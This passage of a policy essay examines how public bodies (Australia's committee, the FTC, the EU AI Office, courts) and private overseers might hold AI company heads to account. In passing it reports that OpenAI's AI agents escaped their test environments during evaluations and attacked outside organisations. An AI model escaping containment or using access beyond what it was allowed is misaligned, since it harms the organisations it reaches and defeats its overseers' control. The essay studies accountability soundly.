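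OpenAI's behavior seems to have changed. Kwon said the company would now notify victims even before it understood what had happened, and that the week before, it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The publicity may have caused the change as much as the hearing did. The government set up a taskforce and began to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government was also considering whether the hack broke Australian law. No penalty is known to have followed.

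### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, had reportedly been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for months when an official confirmed the investigation at the end of September (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

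The subpoenas might produce internal details missing from OpenAI's posts about the summer, such as who knew about the escaped agents in June and who decided to resume the tests. METR could not investigate most of this. But the FTC keeps such material confidential, and the public usually sees it only if the agency sues or settles.

The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices. A company that advertises careful testing and doesn't do it has probably deceived someone, and a company that lets its agents damage outsiders may have acted unfairly. Building AI very fast is neither unfair nor deceptive. If the FTC finds a violation, it can do more than impose a fine. It has settled earlier data-security cases with orders requiring regular outside assessments for up to twenty years. A similar order against an AI company would give an auditor a legal right of access.

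The investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC has reason to ask METR for information, since METR's staff may have seen things at OpenAI that the company removed from the published report. But companies may admit fewer evaluators if a federal agency can obtain what those evaluators see.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. He belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. By early December the FTC had announced no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic. Eight state attorneys general moved faster on a different issue, suing OpenAI in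 October under consumer protection law over young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT.

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, bring in outside experts to test the models, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, far more than a fine under California's SB 53.

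The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). Including Chinese companies weakens a company's excuse to the regulator that it can't slow down because its competitors won't, since the regulator can make the same demands of those competitors, at least for models they sell in Europe.

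In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their agents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies released voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which models were responsible and whether any took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

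Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these attacks, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This reading is workable, but it allows the regulator to act only after a model has escaped. If a court rejects it, the Commission will have little power over the stage at which OpenAI's agents did their worst damage.

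Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. So far its new powers have given it information but have produced very little for anyone else.

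### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All these bodies asked whether the companies had been careful enough. In the same year the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, penalised Anthropic for keeping two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy specific to the government. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the department's term. Anthropic refused on 26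 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal from defense systems within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Defense contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but other parts of the federal government still can.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, which disagreed about the result.

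| | Defense procurement law (Section 3252) | Supply chain security law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the department | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

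In California Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. In Washington the majority concluded that the refused contract term had prompted the exclusion, and found no link to Anthropic's public advocacy (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). The two judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also ruled that Hegseth's failure to give the legally required notice was harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest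 and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was about (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed several earlier rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

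The Pentagon has a reasonable defense. No government has to buy a product on terms it dislikes, and a general can't rely on software that may refuse an order halfway through an operation. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a private company decide what an army may lawfully do. But the department could have bought from another company, and it went further and barred its contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Even on the majority's account, in which Hegseth bore no grudge, Anthropic lost that business because it would not remove two limits that its chief executive thought morally important. Other developers will have noticed that refusing the Pentagon can lose them business.

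The dispute was about how the military uses a model rather than how fast companies build new ones, so it bears only indirectly on the race. It is evidence that the American government will put pressure on a company whose caution gets in its way, and the government might respond the same way to a company that delayed a model the military wanted.

### Governments that want to win

In September President Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, after Amodei and other industry leaders had asked for more time, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", in remarks reported by CBS News and the Associated Press. When six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, Trump presented it as a way for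 them to police themselves.

A company head who pleads necessity says that somebody worse will win if the company slows down. A government that wants its own country to win has usually already accepted that argument. If Altman or Amodei had to justify his speed to officials of this administration, they might criticize his security or his politics, but they would be unlikely to ask whether he needed to go so fast, because they want him to. The officials would be judging their own cause too, though less directly. They don't own shares in OpenAI, but they expect to gain from what it builds, and they would have to answer for having let it race.

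American officials disagree with one another, and the executive branch does not control all of them. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon, and the Pentagon lost the use of one of its two laws. The FTC is investigating companies that the president praises, although its chairman also sits on the president's task force. State attorneys general don't answer to Washington and have acted independently throughout. Those of two states attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring.

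Foreign governments have less reason to want an American company to win, but they may be partial for other reasons. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The accusation is convenient for him, but Europe does have its own developers, such as the French company Mistral, which would gain if OpenAI had to slow down. Australia wants American AI companies to invest there, and its committee spent part of the same hearings on a copyright dispute with them. A regulator in a country with no AI industry and no hope of attracting one would be the most neutral, but it would have almost no power over the companies.

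### The five conditions

Public bodies can demand information that private bodies can only request, and a witness who lies to a court risks prison. But public bodies have to know what to demand. Australia learned about the Medicare breach from the company that caused it, and the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers. The EU has a panel of 60 scientific experts to advise it, but evaluators embedded in a company would notice problems far sooner than regulators reading its answers.

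None of these bodies needs a company's money or goodwill, so they are more independent than any private forum. Federal judges are the most independent, since they serve for life and need nothing from either side. The FTC and the Pentagon are independent of the companies but not on the question of how fast to develop AI, because they belong to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead.

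Public bodies' clearest advantage is their standing to speak for the public. Voters elected the Australian committee and the state attorneys general, and elected politicians chose the people who run the FTC and the Commission. But each body answers to one electorate, and OpenAI's agents had already reached more than 100 organisations around the world. Musk had the weakest claim to speak for the public, because he was suing over his own donations and runs a competing company.

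The courts explain their decisions better than any other forum, public or private. Anyone can read why the Washington majority sided with the Pentagon and why Henderson thought it was wrong. The Australian committee questioned its witnesses in public, which is nearly as useful. The FTC and the Commission have so far published little except that they are asking questions. No public body has given reasons for or against how fast any of these companies is moving.

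Employees can't reverse a fine or an injunction by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did with the board's dismissal of Altman. But the court rejected Musk's claims about the charity as too late, Australia had imposed no penalty, and by early December neither the FTC nor the Commission had done more than demand information. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions, which was the most visible penalty any public body imposed on these companies in 2026.

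## Arguments over whether the judge must be public

People who disagree about who should judge the heads of AI companies mostly disagree about whether a public body that has the right to judge them but does it badly is worse than a private one that judges well without that right. They also disagree about the factual question of whether a private overseer can keep restraining a company that stands to make a great deal of money.

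### Acting without consent

The philosophical case for a public judge comes from Dennis Thompson's 1987 book *Political Ethics and Public Office*. Democratic officials are supposed to act with citizens' consent, and Thompson thinks this creates a further problem for an official who is about to do wrong for a good reason. In a passage that de Wijze quotes, he argues that officials who obtain consent are not uniquely guilty, while those who act without it commit a second wrong, against the democratic process, and "cast doubt on the justifiability of the decision itself".

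The argument depends mostly on that last step. Citizens can judge a hard decision only if they know the facts and can debate it openly, so an official who deceives them prevents them from judging whether the deception was justified. Confidential approval from a wise adviser would not help, because citizens could not examine the adviser's reasons either.

Some philosophers are stricter than Thompson. Shugarman, one of the critics de Wijze answers, thinks dirty hands in a democracy are a contradiction in terms. Sissela Bok allows officials to deceive people only where the public has debated and approved the practice in advance, as with the tricks police may use to catch criminals. Bok's version is the easiest to apply to AI. Voters can't debate every model, but a legislature could decide beforehand what risks a company may impose on other people and what it must show before doing so.

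Thompson's argument does not fully apply to company heads, who have no public mandate to exceed. A defender of the companies could say that they take risks within the law, as airlines and chemical plants do, and answer to their owners and customers.

But airlines and chemical plants do not decide how much danger their neighbors should accept. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Altman telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, since people accept road deaths for the sake of driving. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and she cites polling in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favored a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards are put in place. Respondents give up nothing by answering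 a poll, so these figures are weak evidence of what people would do if they had to make a sacrifice, but they are good evidence that Altman cannot presume the public's consent.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) gives this objection a firmer basis than Thompson's. Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful to account. In a delegation model, it is the people who handed over the power, and in a participation model, it is the people whom the power affects. If an international bank pays for a dam, the governments that fund the bank can call its managers to account under the first model, and the villagers whose fields the dam floods can do so under the second.

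Under the delegation model, Altman answers to OpenAI's directors and Amodei to Anthropic's, so no public judge is needed. Under the participation model, both executives answer to everyone their systems might hurt, whether or not they were elected. Thompson's conclusion about ministers extends to executives only under the participation model. That model seems better for AI, because the companies themselves say the danger falls on all of humanity.

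### Many hands

Thompson's other contribution is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone to blame in a large organisation. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of the book, sets out Thompson's test for responsibility. Officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The causal condition is deliberately weak, requiring only that the outcome would not have happened without them. People who fought a policy bear less responsibility than those who pushed it, and people with more knowledge or resources bear more.

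An executive can use the race rationale to dispute both parts of the test. He can argue that the harm would have happened without him, because a rival would soon have built an equally dangerous model, and that competition compelled him to act as he did. Thompson's discussion of Abe Beame, the mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s, suggests a reply. Thompson does not really blame Beame for what he had to do to control the crisis, but Beame deserved a great share of the blame for the accounting practices that caused it, because he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director. Someone judging an AI executive would similarly have to ask what he did to start or speed up the race before accepting that it compelled him.

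Answering that takes old emails and testimony from reluctant witnesses, which favors a court or a legislature. Private overseers also share responsibility for the releases they approve. If a model cleared by OpenAI's safety committee does damage, the committee's members are poorly placed to say who was at fault. A regulator that licensed models would have the same problem. This part of the argument therefore supports separating whoever approves a release from whoever judges it afterwards, and it supports a public body mainly for the judging.

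### Doubts about public judges

Dobel has doubts about relying on the popular will alone because, he writes, special interests too often dominate legislatures, and the poor, the unorganised, children and future generations are seldom adequately represented. Each of these groups has a stake in AI, and so do foreigners, who cannot vote for the American officials with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic. Austin concedes a related point, that financial and political incentives push everyone involved toward acceleration.

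A defender of public judges can reply that Americans have ways to change a legislature that ignores them, but can't win a seat among Anthropic's trustees by campaigning. That doesn't help a Kenyan. A better reply is that there are many public bodies, and they don't all want the same company or country to win.

The companies also help shape the public judge's powers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. To stop a company from training a model, the commerce secretary would have to sign a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The court would give no deference to the regulator, and its order would expire after 45 days unless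 the government proved its case again. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending" danger under the draft. The bill would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

Wiblin is a critic describing a draft that may change. Some of the hurdles are also reasonable, since stopping a training run can cost a company enormous sums and Anthropic had just seen what an unfriendly government department could do. But a judge who must start again every 45 days, with no deference to the people who know the evidence, would rarely stop anything. Calling for a public judge is therefore not enough, because a legislature can create one that is almost unusable.

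### Toner and McCauley's essay

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, came to favor public judges through experience. In May 2024 they argued in the *Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. They thought that OpenAI's arrangements could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, so governments had to build their own rules. According to The Decoder, they also cited the recent departure of many safety experts as a sign of how the company had changed since Altman's return.

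Private governance had close to the most favorable conditions at OpenAI in 2023. If directors there could not withstand the pressure for profit, directors at an ordinary company probably could not either. This argument is weakest in generalizing from one company to all of them, since OpenAI's directors made avoidable mistakes and a better prepared body might do better. But every AI company depends, as OpenAI did, on staff and suppliers who can leave.

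Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine within days. They relied on the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they also defended the board's response to concerns about AI safety.

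Taylor and Summers answered the charge against Altman but hardly addressed the argument about profit. A chief executive can be candid with directors who agree with him. Toner and McCauley were worried about what happens when the directors want to slow down and the shareholders do not, and six months of good relations is no evidence about that.

OpenAI has since moved closer to their conclusion, at least on paper. In a blueprint for federal rules, it argues that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to see that powerful AI is developed responsibly, through public accountability, independent oversight and representative government that can change course. It also expects AI that speeds up AI research to increase competitive pressure and create problems that existing institutions can't handle. Given these views, OpenAI has little reason to claim that its own committee is enough.

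### Trustees as surrogates

The most developed defense of a private judge starts from the fact that many people cannot hold the powerful to account. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls the remedy surrogate accountability, in which a third party sets standards, finds facts or imposes sanctions on their behalf. For example, a human rights group may campaign against a dictator's suppliers on behalf of people who would be imprisoned for doing so themselves. Rubenstein considers this arrangement second-best, partly because the people it serves usually cannot punish a surrogate who serves them badly.

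Anthropic's trustees fit the description fairly well. Most people who bear the risk of a dangerous model have no power over Anthropic, while the trustees can at least change some of its directors. The people at risk did not choose the trustees, but human rights groups are not elected either. On this view, the trustees' lack of a mandate is no objection if nobody would act otherwise.

The argument holds only as far as that last condition does. Californians have an attorney general and a legislature, so for them a private surrogate supplements something better. The argument is strongest for people in countries whose governments have no power over an American company. But those people would have little reason to choose these trustees, none of whom has given a view on what people abroad would accept.

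On Grant and Keohane's participation model, the trustees would have to answer to the people at risk, who don't appoint them, don't receive reports from them and can't remove them. On the delegation model, they answer to whoever gave them their power. The trustees elect their own successors, but Anthropic's board chose the original trustees, and the founders can dissolve the Trust with enough support from shareholders. So the trustees' authority began with, and can be ended by, the executives they are meant to judge. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Their character may well be good enough for years, but outsiders can do little if it isn't.

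A child does not choose a court-appointed guardian either, but that surrogate files accounts with a judge, who can dismiss a bad one. Grant and Keohane list several ways to hold the powerful to account that need no election, including legal action, judgment by peers and damage to reputation. The trustees could expose themselves to the last two by publishing what they advised and why. They would still need a court or a public official with the right to enforce the Trust, which Anthropic's design does not provide.

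Just Security published a proposal for overseers independent of both governments and corporations: oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users, "answerable only to the public interest". Having several would help, because a company could not quietly win them all over. But if they answer only to the public interest, no one can dismiss them, and they have to decide for themselves what that interest requires.

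### Speed and knowledge

Many people who accept all this still prefer private judges for now, because private judges can act in time. Members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post, make a moderate version of this case in Tech Policy Press. They agree that legislation is necessary, because it supplies baseline rules and enforcement, but say it is not sufficient. Their article describes self-governance as weaker than law but faster. They have a stake in the idea because they serve on such a board, though they also know its limits.

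The case for a private judge is strong when the decision is about a particular release. OpenAI's safety committee can quickly get more data from people who know the model. A court needs a plaintiff, a regulator needs a legal basis, and both need somebody to explain the technical evidence. Wiblin adds that events now move so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments. But he concludes that more journalists, experts and employees should object loudly, partly because the companies fear losing the staff they need.

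Nimbleness also makes commitments easier to drop, though. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause in one revision, while a legislature repealing a similar law would have had to do it in public, with opponents speaking. The practical case shows who should make the quick first decision, but not that the same people should have the last word on the company's conduct over several years.

### Amoral drift

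Even people who trust today's private judges may doubt that they will last. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe one way good intentions fail, which they call amoral drift. It can happen even if no one stops caring about the harm.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each with a different owner. It runs cleanly, and each share is worth $100. Running it dirtily would raise the value to $110 a share but do $50 million of damage to strangers. The owners care a little about strangers, and each minds a dollar of damage to a stranger as much as losing a tenth of a cent. An owner who personally made the decision would therefore mind the damage as much as losing $50,000.

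If the owners vote on whether to go dirty, each compares a $10 gain with a $50,000 moral cost. A single vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but that shrinks the gain and the cost in the same proportion, so the owners vote to stay clean.

Now a buyer who plans to run the company dirtily offers $105 for every share, whether or not the bid succeeds, and will pay no more to anyone it buys out later. An owner who sells gets the extra $5 if the bid fails and loses nothing by selling if it succeeds. The moral cost still arises only if that one share decides the outcome. If the chance of that is one in a million, the expected cost is five cents. Nearly everyone sells, so a million people together bring about damage they would have voted against.

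No buyer can capture OpenAI or Anthropic in quite this way, because buying ordinary shares does not bring control. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, applied the idea to AI companies after the OpenAI crisis, in which a buyer could hire the staff instead. Microsoft offered OpenAI's employees jobs, so each had to decide alone whether to sign a letter that would go out anyway. An employee who thought the directors had a point gained little by refusing to sign, since one missing signature would not have saved them, and risked being left at an empty company. The directors kept legal control of OpenAI throughout, but they would have controlled very little once the staff left.

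The argument can be extended to companies that nobody is trying to raid. A cautious developer needs money and staff, and both can go to a faster rival. Its overseers see that each delay loses money and talent but barely changes what the industry does, so each time it is sensible to give way a little. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, cites Anthropic's abandoned pledge as an example and quotes the company saying it did not make sense "to make unilateral commitments" while competitors rushed ahead. That statement is consistent with drift, but also with people honestly concluding that the pledge was useless.

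Anthropic's design blocks some of the drift, because impatient shareholders can neither outvote the founders nor force the directors to accept a lucrative bid. However, Gadinis (2026) writes in teaching slides on AI companies that corporate form allocates authority over safety but never directs how anyone uses it.

### Companies that foundations own

Danish companies provide evidence against the idea that owners without a profit motive must give way or fail. Charitable foundations have controlled some of the largest companies in Denmark for decades, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Foundation boards, like Anthropic's trustees, usually choose their own successors and have no personal claim on the profits.

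Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for over twenty years. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), which he wrote with Caspar Rose, found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as other listed companies on risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits and market value relative to assets. Later work by Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, change managers less often and survive longer. By one estimate, they are about six times as likely as other companies to last forty years.

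Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale also studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Their *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) measured how separate each foundation was from the company it owned, for instance by whether different people sat on the two boards. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen think that distance lets the foundation's board look at the company as an outside owner would. This finding is a concern for OpenAI, whose two boards largely overlap.

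These studies show that a company can prosper for generations under owners who don't profit from it. It is much less clear whether such owners restrain the company. All of the studies measure financial success, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the owners' distance from the company helps because it keeps managers focused on profit. A foundation could do well on these measures without ever making its company give up profit for the public good.

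The comparison is also uncertain. Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, which may explain part of the long survival. Researchers could not assign companies to foundations at random, as others did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Most of these companies also sell products that change slowly, and they can fund their own growth, so they don't have to win over new investors every year.

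Novo Nordisk is the example closest to a race, because it competes with Eli Lilly to sell weight-loss drugs. In October 2025 its chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation that holds most of the company's votes. The foundation thought the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market, so it held the company's leaders to account because it wanted them to move faster.

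Unlike Anthropic's Trust, Danish foundations also have a public supervisor that can remove board members who neglect their duties. The best evidence that private guardians last therefore comes from a country where the state supervises them.

### Joining the two

The natural compromise is to let private bodies find the facts and public bodies act on them. If evaluators had to report to a regulator and the regulator had to respond, the findings would have consequences and the regulator would hear of incidents sooner.

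Several proposals take this form. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would embed outside evaluators in the leading companies, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Thomas would have the industry write binding safety rules under government oversight, modeled on the regulation of American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers belong to and pay for a private regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. A similar system for AI would reduce the pressure behind amoral drift, because careful companies would not be at a disadvantage if their competitors had to follow the same rules. But it would cover only competitors inside the country, and the companies could write lenient rules for themselves.

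Combining two bodies can also combine their faults, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator had the authority and could impose sanctions, but it let authorised Boeing employees do much of the certification work because they had the knowledge. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a congressional investigation later found that some of those employees had known of safety problems and not passed them on. Because the regulator relied on Boeing's employees for information, its independence did little to help it learn of those problems.

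The same could happen with AI evaluators. A company that can redact what METR publishes might also influence what reaches the regulator, and a regulator with few technical staff would not notice what was missing. Thompson's problem of many hands would also recur. After an accident, the company could say it had passed its audit, the auditor could say it had followed the approved method, and the regulator could say it had relied on the auditor.

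Evaluators may also learn less if prosecutors can obtain everything they see, which the Federal Trade Commission's interest in METR suggests could happen. A legal right of access would stop companies from shutting evaluators out, but it could not make employees talk freely.

These faults are partly avoidable. The evaluator can send its full findings to the regulator before the company sees the draft, someone other than the company can choose and pay the evaluator, and the regulator can have a deadline to respond. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told a reporter that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A paper she co-wrote also warns that the industry may capture its assessors, and that audit requirements may protect big companies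 from smaller rivals.

The White House accord has the opposite defect from Boeing's arrangement, because it provides almost no public oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Even a well-designed scheme would also be limited because much of what it would rely on does not exist yet. In its markup of a proposal for governing advanced AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements depended on unfinished evaluation methods, undeveloped measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and certified assessors who had yet to be trained. It expected this work to take years. If a law demanded audits before then, companies would hire whoever was available, and regulators would receive confident reports on questions the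 auditors did not know how to answer.
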